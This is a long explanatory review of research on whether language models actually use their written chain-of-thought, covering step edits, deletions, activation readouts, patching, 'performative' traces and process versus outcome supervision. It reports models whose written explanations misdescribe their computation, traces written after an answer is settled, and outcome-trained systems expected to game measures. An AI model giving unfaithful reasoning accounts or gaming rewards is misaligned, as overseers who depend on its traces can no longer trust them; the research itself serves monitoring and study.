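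Next, they changed only the explicit statements about the lock, replacing "unlocked" with "locked" or the reverse wherever the word appeared next to the file's name. This altered the decision in only one pair. In one edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B, alpha.log was now described as unlocked, but the instruction not to touch it remained, and the model left the file alone. The action seems to have followed the plan and the conclusion, which the edit had left in place, so a tester judging by this edit alone might have wrongly concluded that the reasoning didn't matter.

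As a control, the researchers put the same lock words into capital letters, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. This had almost no effect, so the edited traces had not simply disrupted the model. Any editing test needs a comparison with a change that preserves the meaning.

Swapping the reasoning also changed Qwen3-8B's answers when the file's lock had flipped once. The model moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version, and in 4 when given its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, when the lock had flipped, swapping the reasoning changed little. The model's own reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303 pairs but did not increase moves of the unlocked file (13 without reasoning, 12 with it).

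These experiments cover two small models from one developer in one simple environment. Larger models may track three flips without writing anything. The full history also stayed in the prompt, whereas many working agents drop or summarise old messages, which would make notes more useful. Still, the results are good evidence that Qwen3-8B relied on its written reasoning in this task. Such reliance can also do harm, because a model that acts on its reasoning will do so even when the reasoning is wrong.

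### Easy items and hard items

The answer depends much less on the trace when the task is easy. When Jia and Mu made Gemma-2-9B continue from an altered step, it went wrong 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (the grade-school word problems mentioned earlier), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors spread more often where the model was weaker.

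The three figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed numbers or operations on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two datasets. They therefore ran a matched comparison, testing both kinds of error on an easy set and a hard one.

| Task | Wrong answers after an altered number or operation | Wrong answers after a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 3.9% | 6.5% |
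| Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard | 64.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error led to wrong answers more often on the harder task. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than replacing it with a very different number.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error, and difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. That conclusion is too strong for arithmetic, where a changed number did more than three times as much damage as a false statement. An error spreads only if it changes a value that the rest of the calculation uses.

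Even when a task requires counting or tracking, a model may not rely on its written count, which is a practical problem for using such tasks as quick probes. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in object-counting problems, Gemma gave a wrong answer only 16.2% of the time. When they inserted false statements into problems about shuffled objects, which are much like the cup problems, it did so 18.5% of the time.

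### What an ignored error means

Jia and Mu call it "silent bypass" when the model continues correctly without mentioning the error, and 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations fell into this group. The model may have reasoned well in these cases, although the name suggests that it didn't use the trace. In one of their examples, the altered step has someone buying 7 more apples instead of 3, but the question is still in the prompt with the original 3. A careful student given this half-finished solution would go back to the question and use 3, with or without a comment. The result shows that the model didn't depend on the altered step, but it doesn't show that the model would have ignored the correct one.

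Whether a model "ignored" or "corrected" an error also depends partly on how those terms are defined. Another language model sorted the continuations, and the share of correct ones it labeled silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. The share of wrong answers doesn't depend on these instructions, so it is the more reliable figure.

Two people labelled a random sample by hand and found that errors had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The program had marked some right answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The hand labels gave 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the three sets stay in the same order, with smaller gaps. A program can score the multistep arithmetic problems more reliably because their answers are whole numbers, but the hand-labelled sample did not include the numerical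 edits behind the 64.5%.

Difficulty is also hard to separate from competence. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model gets the task right, so a "hard" task is one that this model is bad at. A weak model may follow a wrong step because it needs the step, or because it can't tell that the step is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and more likely to follow errors on all three sets. The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the types of error stay the same. Gemma followed errors 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where it was right 93% of the time, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where it was right 36% of the time.

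DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on long reasoning traces, followed errors only 5.1% of the time on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, even though its ordinary accuracy was low in this test. The researchers suggest that its training taught it to check its work. If so, a low rate of copied errors could mean either that a model checks its written steps or that it doesn't use them.

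### Edits that change the method

An edit can also make the model switch to another way of getting the answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums of two three-digit numbers, which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b can probably do with or without written steps. For 111 + 435, a typical trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one number in the trace, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641.

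On average, the next result followed the change 39.3% of the time. Near the end, where the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

When the model could continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In another 13%, it used the wrong number in its reasoning but still gave the right sum. In the remaining 10%, it added an extra step to make the wrong number fit, such as adding 500 and then subtracting 325 when the problem was to add 175.

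The researchers then tested whether the model would have treated an ordinary step the same way. They left the text of one step of the sum unchanged and substituted internal values at a chosen layer of the network. Changes in the middle layers usually altered the result, while changes near the bottom or the top usually didn't. A likely explanation is that the lower layers detect the mismatch and the network then relies less on the mismatched number, but a change in the middle layers comes too late to be detected this way.

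If this is right, the model may have used the original 511 and stopped using the number only because it was wrong. An answer that stays the same after an edit then shows that the model could reach it another way, but not whether the model did so when the steps were unedited. The evidence comes mostly from one model and one step in a standardised trace, but the problem could affect any test that inserts errors.

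### Removing one step at a time

A test can delete a correct step instead of inserting a false one, and anyone with paid access to a model can run it. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran three tests of this kind on ten large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models whose weights are public. They removed one sentence of the trace at a time, showed the model one sentence alone, and shuffled the sentences. A model that needs its steps should often change its answer when a sentence is missing, and should rarely reach the answer from a single sentence.

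These are their figures for GSM8K.

| Model | Answer changes when one step is missing | One step alone gives the answer | Answer changes when steps are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 2.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 26.8% |
| Six open models with up to 8 billion parameters (average) | 55% | 14% | not given |

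Basu and Chakraborty call the steps of most large models "decorative" and say that these models decide on an answer first and write an explanation afterwards. The tests can't support the claim that the models decide first. The contrast with small models fits the difficulty gradient, though, since GSM8K is easy for the large ones.

In one of their problems, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Claude wrote two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18, and still answered $18 when either step was missing. Without the first step, the second still contains the answer. Without the second, the model only has to multiply 9 by 2. Claude might have used both steps when it first solved the problem, but the test would still have counted both as unnecessary.

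Long traces contain much more of this redundancy. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote seven steps for the same problem, and three of them only repeated earlier steps. If a value appears in three places, removing one leaves two, so a tester would have to remove all three together. A ten-step trace has 1,023 possible sets of steps to remove.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain why one step alone is so often enough, because a model that combined several steps should need more than one. But Claude's line with the 9 eggs doesn't include the price, so the model must still have had the question to get $18 from it. With the question in the prompt, it can solve an easy problem from the beginning. The high figures in the middle column therefore show much the same thing as a high no-step baseline, that the model can manage without its steps.

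A high rate of changed answers isn't clear evidence of step-by-step reasoning either. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Ultra changed its answer after 88.7% of deletions on GSM8K, but it solved only 43% of the problems, so many of its answers may have been unstable. MiniMax-M2.5, which the paper presents as coming closer to using its reasoning, also solved fewer problems than the other large models in the table.

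Redundancy is easier to handle on probe tasks. A program can compute which value belongs on each line, so it can change every copy of a value at once and update all the lines that follow from it. The altered trace is then consistent, and researchers know in advance what answer it leads to.

### Steps that work together and steps that stand in for each other

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues proposed a True Thinking Score designed to account for redundant steps. They distinguish two ways a step can contribute. In an AND case, the answer needs both the step and what came before it, as when each line of a calculation supplies a number for the next. In an OR case, either one is enough, as when the model solves a problem and then solves it again as a check. Altering the check doesn't change the answer as long as the original solution is there, so the check would appear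 useless in an ordinary editing test.

The score therefore tests each step twice, with the earlier steps intact and with errors in them. Each time, the researchers stop the trace right after the step, ask for the final result, and measure the model's confidence in its answer. They then repeat this with small random changes to the numbers in the step. If c is the confidence with the step as written and c′ the confidence with the altered step, the score is

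TTS = ½ ( |c − c′| with earlier steps intact + |c − c′| with earlier steps altered ).

In an invented example of an AND step, altering the step might lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 when the earlier steps are intact, a difference of 0.8. When the earlier steps have been altered, confidence is 0.1 whether or not this step is altered too, so the difference is zero. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4. For an OR step, confidence might be 0.9 with or without the alteration when the earlier steps are intact. When they contain errors, the step alone keeps confidence at 0.9, and altering it lowers confidence to 0.1. The score is again 0.4, although a test with only intact earlier steps would have given zero. A step that makes no difference in either situation scores zero.

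A score above 0.5 requires an effect in both situations, and such scores are rare. For a Qwen-2.5 model on problems from the AIME competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. Even steps in which the model appears to check itself can score close to zero, as about 12% did for the Qwen model and 21% for a Nemotron model. Much larger models also produce low-scoring steps. On the MATH competition problems, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance, which is an independent sign that many steps were dispensable.

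Zhao and colleagues see their AIME results as evidence against the idea that harder problems make traces more faithful. But low scores on many steps are compatible with Jia and Mu's gradient, because a long trace on a hard problem can contain a few essential steps among many unimportant ones.

The score also misses an OR between a step and the question, because the test alters the earlier steps but leaves the question intact. If the model can work out a value from the question alone, altering the step changes nothing in either situation, and the step scores zero even if the model normally reads the value from it. A tester can largely rule this out by using problems on which the model's accuracy without steps is close to chance.

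### Early steps and late steps

Several results suggest that late steps matter less than early ones. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through a trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors halfway through and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early error has more steps left to affect. The rate of wrong answers rose from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more did.

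In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a reasoning step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They report that the fall was largest for steps 70 to 85% of the way through a trace, and suggest that later steps could be cut.

This is weak evidence, since it comes from three small models with 100 examples per task. The test removes every step after the peak, so a small effect can also mean that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. On a logic task with 16 steps, the peak for two of the models was the last step, so there were no later steps to remove. The paper's text and tables also disagree about which of two models got which score on that task.

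Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, that later steps score higher on average. Their method probably explains much of the difference. They ask for the answer immediately after each step. Early in a long problem, the model can't answer yet, so its confidence is low whether or not the step contains an error. The step therefore scores close to zero even if everything later depends on it. Jia and Mu let the model continue, so an early error can affect later steps.

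In the ducks problem, the line that gives 9 eggs would look unimportant if the model had to answer right away and couldn't yet multiply 9 by 2, but essential if the model went on to do that multiplication. Making the model answer right away shows only whether it can already give the answer, so a tester who wants to know whether later steps use a value should alter that value and let the model finish.

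## Looking inside the model for the intermediate values

Altering a written value and letting the model finish can show that later steps use the value, but not how the model computed it or whether the model had already computed the final answer before writing anything. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They train a readout to recover a value from those states, then replace some of the states to see whether the answer changes.

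### Activation readouts

Suppose a model reads "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?" and a researcher wants to know when it has worked out that B is 5. The researcher picks one layer and one token, such as the question mark, runs the model on thousands of problems of the same form, and saves the state at that spot each time. A short program labels every saved state with the correct value of B, and the researcher trains a readout on the pairs. In the usual linear version, each digit d has its own list of weights w_d and a constant b_d, and its score for a state h is

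score(d) = w_d · h + b_d.

The dot means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding the results. The readout's prediction is the digit with the highest score. Repeating this for every layer and token shows at which layer and token the value becomes available.

A readout can give the right value even if the network never did the sum. If many of its training states came from problems containing "2+3", for example, it can learn to link those digits with 5. The test problems should therefore use sums that did not occur in training. The readout's score should also be compared with the score from always picking the most common value, which can beat the 10% expected from a blind guess among ten digits without using the states at all. A low score doesn't show that the value is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

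Checkable tasks suit this method because a program can label every intermediate value in thousands of problems.

### Activation patching

A readout may recover a value that the network never uses. Activation patching tests whether the network uses a value by copying states from one run of the model into another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues applied it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) to problems such as 226 − 68. They ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its states. Then they ran 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with the saved version, and let the rest of the network continue. If the model now favors 38 over 158, the answer depends on something in that component's output. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or another may supply the same information.

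Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, express the effect as a fraction. They use a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in a single move, and copy states from the clean run into the corrupted run. If D is how strongly the model prefers the clean prompt's answer to the corrupted prompt's answer (the difference between their log probabilities), then

share restored = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted).

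If D is 6 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the preference, because (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5.

As with edits to a written trace, researchers can calculate in advance which answer a transplanted value should produce. If the model gives exactly that answer, that is much stronger evidence that it uses the value than if its answer merely changes.

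### Chained equations

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used both methods on chains of short equations. They tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, with solved examples in the prompt to show the format. Given A=1+B and B=2+3, a model copies out the equations, writes B=5, substitutes it to get A=1+5, and writes A=6. The models solved nearly all of these problems. The researchers trained a separate readout for each combination of token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the first set.

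Before the written reasoning began, each model's best readout recovered the final value, A, only 18% to 26% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy reached 93% for the smallest model and 100% for the other eight. Five of the nine models had the same score beforehand, 17.8%, which is probably what a readout would get by always choosing the most common value. The readouts therefore provide no evidence that those five models had computed A before they started writing.

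The timing also fits step-by-step work. On chains of three equations, the readouts for Qwen2.5-7B first passed 90% accuracy for each value in the line where the model wrote that value: C in "C=3", then B in "B=5", then A in "A=6". When the question included a variable that the answer didn't need, no readout recovered its value more than 44% of the time.

Readouts recovered the intermediate value B between 29% and 67% of the time before the reasoning started, so some of the models had apparently begun to work it out while reading the question. To see whether Qwen2.5-7B used this early result, the researchers patched its states in blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. Patching "B=2+3" in the question barely changed the value of B that the model later wrote, but patching the same equation in the written reasoning did change it. The final answer likewise depended on the last few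 written equations and hardly at all on the question. In most of the other model families, the question had a weak effect on B.

These patches resemble edits to the text. The state at a written 5 encodes that the token is a 5, so replacing it with the state at a written 6 is much like changing the digit. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that internal states mix several kinds of information. The readouts suggest that the final value was missing until late in the trace, which a text edit couldn't show.

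The study tests only whether the answer comes from the trace or directly from the question. It deliberately leaves out whether something in the model's state before it starts writing shapes the trace. During patching, the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed and let the model produce only the number they were interested in. They caution that the results may not hold for tasks so simple that the model doesn't need a trace.

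### Inside a single sum

When a model writes the result of a sum as one token, it has to do the sum in a single forward pass. Its method can be very different from the schoolbook one, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, mentioned earlier. Anthropic's researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other finds only the last digit, which must be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1, although the model's explanation of its method included that step.

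The researchers also altered the last-digit path. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in many other texts, including a citation where it helps the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses that component to add last digits.

Nikankin and colleagues found many such rules in Llama3-8B. A readout could recover the answer accurately only at the last token of the prompt and from layer 16 onward, about halfway up the network. They examined neurons (units within a layer) in the upper half. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron makes the answers that match its rule slightly more likely, and for 226 − 68 their combined effect is largest for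 158.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of them fitted a rule the researchers could identify. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The models still solved many of these problems because other rules supported the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of sums. They note that their models read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

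Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and found a more orderly method. The networks represent a number partly as a position on a line, which gives its rough size, and partly as positions on four dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In symbols, the code for a number a consists of a itself together with

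cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Adding two numbers then means turning the dials. On the dial that repeats every 10, 36 is at 6, and turning the dial forward by 59 takes it to 5. On the dial that repeats every 100, the same turn goes from 36 to 95. In GPT-J, one of the three models, parts of the network mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the codes for both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the code for the sum, and later layers turn that code into an answer.

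In a stricter patching test, the researchers inserted a reconstruction of a number's state built only from the nine values in the formula, instead of copying the whole state. Copying the whole state raised the model's score for the right sum by 8.34 points, and the reconstruction raised it by 7.21. A reconstruction from nine powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. The nine values in the formula therefore capture most of what GPT-J uses to add. They are less effective for multiplication and whole-number division, where a general-purpose compression of the states worked better.

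The two accounts disagree about whether the network has an algorithm, but they overlap, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 carries the same information as one position on the dial that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic codes are only part of the mechanism, and the weaker results outside addition support their view. Neither account describes the network as going through the columns from right to left.

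### Tracking moves in one pass

Li, Guo and Andreas trained small models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the new order after each one, without written reasoning. They described four ways a network might do this and predicted what readouts and patching would show for each.

| Method | What happens from layer to layer | What a readout of the final order should show |
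|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | Each layer applies the next move | Each layer adds one move to the length it can handle |
| All moves together | A fixed number of layers does everything | Short and long sequences become readable at the same layer |
| Merging neighbors | Each layer combines adjacent groups of moves | The length doubles with each layer |
| Odd or even, then merging | Early layers find whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and merging supplies the rest | Odd or even is readable early, while the length for the full order doubles with each layer |

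The trained models matched one of the two merging patterns. The researchers found no sign that any model applied one move per layer or handled all the moves together. Liu, Ash and colleagues had shown that merging was possible in theory. It is a shortcut because the layers don't need to hold the order after each move in turn.

Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce models that used different methods. Models that relied on the odd-or-even rule had parts in their early layers that attended mainly to moves made up of an odd number of swaps. They also made a characteristic error on longer sequences, where they still got odd or even right after they began to get the order wrong. A tester can look for this error without looking inside the network. Li and colleagues stress that matching a method's pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses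 that method, because the real mechanism may be more complicated.

### Steps between lines and shortcuts within them

These results are compatible with the findings on chained equations, because these results concern a single pass, while Kudo and colleagues followed values across many passes. A model that writes "36 + 59 = 95, 95 + 48 = 143" may find 95 by combining a rough size with a last digit, then use the written 95 to find 143 in the same way. It would then be working step by step from one equation to the next but taking a shortcut within each equation.

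Whether a trace is faithful therefore depends on its level of detail. "The total so far is 95" can accurately report a value the network computed and used, while "I carried the 1" misdescribes how it did the addition. To find out whether a model adds a list number by number, a tester should look for the running totals, because a missing carry only shows that the model didn't use the schoolbook method for one addition.

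A network that can merge moves can also do the work of several written lines in one pass, if the problem is short enough. The study of chained equations used solved examples to instruct the models to write every value, so its results don't show that the models couldn't do two small additions at once.

### A count that doesn't reach the output

Dai and Fan used readouts to study what happens inside a network when it miscounts identical items. They examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, at four depths. For rows of items within a model's counting limit, a readout at the last token of the prompt gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in early layers. By the last layer, the readout's accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

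Past the limit, no layer gave the exact count any more, but the early layers kept a rough indication of the row's length. In five of the models, the readout at the earliest depth still rose with the true count, at 30% to 50% of its former rate, and in the sixth it barely rose. In the last layer, the readout fell as the row got longer. These results are weaker than Venkatesh's on smaller models, where readouts recovered the correct count almost perfectly while the output was wrong.

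The researchers then edited the count. Changing the value that could be read at the last token almost never changed the answer, so the models did not take their answers from it. Shifting the count at every item in the row, from the middle layers upward, changed the answer in three of the six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. It had no effect in the other three.

Transplanting states from one row to another worked better. Dai and Fan took the states of the last 8 to 12 items in one row, put them into a row of a different length, and let the second row continue. If the states carry the running count and the first row had 30 items, the model should answer 35 after five more items, whatever the second row's length. The models gave exactly the expected answer in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. In those cases, the states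 near the end of a row evidently carried a total that the network could add to.

They tried the same transplant in Gemma-4-26B on a history of objects swapping places. The model's answers matched the transplanted arrangement 28% to 59% of the time, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time, so the edit had changed the tracked arrangement without making the text unreadable. When the model reasoned before it answered, it undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases by going back over the written history, a record that a row of identical items doesn't provide.

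### Answers that are readable early

If a readout can recover the final answer near the start of a trace, the rest of the trace may look like a performance. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but continues to write as if still working it out. They tested the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard graduate-level science questions.

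Researchers used three methods to predict a model's final choice from the first part of its trace. The first was a readout that draws on all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily, since a readout of a single token did little better than chance. The second was to cut the trace short and make the model answer. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the text and either named the answer the original model had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell.

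On MMLU, the readout and the forced answer were often right from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace than the readout's. For example, if the readout's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% over the whole trace and the monitor's rose from 40% to 95%, the gap would be 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The researchers calculated this difference in slope over short stretches of the trace and averaged the results. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between easy and hard questions was much smaller for that model.

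A gap near zero means that the readout and the monitor improved at similar rates, though one may still have been more accurate than the other. The monitor's instructions also make some gap likely whenever a model goes through the options before naming one, even if it's actually checking them.

Models often answer MMLU questions correctly without writing out any steps, so an early readable answer is about what we would expect. The remaining text can still change the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first, the readout's top answer was the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the readout switched to another answer. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have given the Python 2 answer.

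Such reversals were also related to how confident the readout was. The model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps in traces where the readout was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Still, much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the readout reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

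### The next name and the final answer

A readout can also recover the final answer whether or not the model has decided on it. A trace that compares several candidates names them, and just before each name the state must contain what the network needs to write it. If that name is also the final answer, the readout will be right. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) designed a control for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

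They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before its trace first named a wrong candidate, using only traces that had not yet named the right one. At that token, they trained one readout to recover the next name and another to recover the final answer. Accuracy was 0.966 for the next name (0.234 by guessing) and 0.221 for the final answer (0.186 by guessing). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240.

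The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The readout was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy was 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who tested just before the answer appeared could easily have taken the high accuracy as evidence that the model had settled on an answer.

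To check that the final-answer readout wasn't too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the states. At a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose to 0.317, so the method could detect a fairly faint signal of that form, though the model could have stored its answer in another form. In a patching experiment, they replaced the state before one wrong name with the state before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random point in the trace. Its final answer almost never changed. They treat this experiment as exploratory, and note that the state just before a name must contain the information the network uses to produce it.

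The same researchers also report a counterexample. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning turned on and applied a readout like that of Boppana and colleagues at points where the next option letter in the trace was not the final answer. This time the readout for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the one for the next letter by only 0.230. The final answer was readable even before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the readout tracked the model's choice, giving the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions therefore probably reflect more than just the next word.

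Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the readout and the chosen positions all differed. They tried a matched comparison, but the next-name readouts didn't train properly on the puzzles. Difficulty may be part of the explanation. Models can answer many MMLU questions from memory, but Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer at once, so there may have been no early answer to find.

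### Mismatches at each step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared internal and written answers at each reasoning step, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They applied the model's output layer to the state at an intermediate layer to get a prediction of the next token. If the correct answer got more than 30% of the probability, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the reasoning trace had already mentioned that answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. On problems about shuffled objects, agreement ranged from 51% to 90% across models.

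In 58% of the mismatches, the internal prediction hardly changed while the model kept writing. The researchers think the model wrote most of this text after it had committed to an answer. Replacing the text left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

That interpretation is open to doubt, because a mismatch can also occur after the trace has stated the answer. If the model is now writing something else, the answer is no longer a likely next token, and the step counts as a mismatch in which little changes. Cutting the trace there would do no harm either, since it already contains the answer. The method is also directly vulnerable to the problem that Han and colleagues identified, because it measures commitment by predicting the next token.

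A trace can be useful even when agreement is low. For the five models that also answered without a trace, writing one tended to raise accuracy most on the tasks where agreement was lowest. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems.

Chained equations avoid much of this ambiguity because the next number the model writes is usually not the final answer. At the token before the 5 in "B=5", a tester can fit one readout to B and another to the final answer, A. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readout for B had passed 90% accuracy by the end of the line "B=5", but the readout for A did not pass 90% until the line "A=6". If A had been readable at "B=5", it couldn't have been because the model was about to write 5. The tester would then have had good reason to patch the model's state at that point to see whether it was using an answer it had not yet written.

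## Training models on checked steps

Whether a model uses its written steps depends partly on how its developers trained it. Outcome supervision gives the model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision also gives it feedback on each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines both methods as having the full text of every step available for training, so they differ only in whether the steps get feedback. Developers can also give feedback on only some of the steps, such as every fifth one.

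### One solution, scored two ways

In an invented problem, a model must start with 6, add 4, multiply by 3 and subtract 5, which gives 25. It writes three lines and makes a mistake in the second.

| Line | Outcome label | Step label | Step scorer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 4 = 10 | Right | Right | 0.98 |
| 10 × 3 = 40 | Right | Wrong | 0.05 |
| 40 − 5 = 25 | Right | Wrong | 0.20 |

Outcome supervision marks the whole solution right because its final answer, 25, matches the answer key. Each step label shows whether everything up to and including that line is correct, so the labels are "wrong" from line 2 onward.

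Developers usually use such labels to train a second network, called a reward model, which then scores new solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two kinds as

p = ORM(q, x)

p_t = PRM([q, x₁ … x_{t−1}], x_t),

where q is the question, x is the whole solution and x_t is its step number t. The outcome reward model (ORM) estimates the probability that the final answer is right. The process reward model (PRM), or step scorer, estimates the probability that step t is right, given the steps before it. A step scorer is typically a language model that learns to predict a label after each step. A single forward pass over a solution then gives a score for every line.

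Developers can have a model write, say, 100 solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score. A common way to score a whole solution is to multiply its step scores, which here gives 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.01. An outcome scorer might give the same solution 0.9 because its final answer is 25.

They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the solutions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes this whole solution more likely, including the line "10 × 3 = 40". With step scores, training can reward the first line and penalize the second.

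### The first comparisons

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argued for the second approach in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). For tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, outcomes arrive too late to train on, so developers can only supervise the reasoning. They also expected capable systems trained on an outcome measure to eventually learn to game it. They compared process supervision to the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. They conceded that training on outcomes can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure.

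Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). In the outcome-based version, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, the same base model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

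The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the outcome-based one and 22.3% for the process-based one. People checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems for each version and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based solutions and 11.4% of the process-based ones. The raters often disagreed. Counting only the solutions in which both raters flagged a mistake lowers these figures to 7.9% and 4.8%, and counting those that either rater flagged raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

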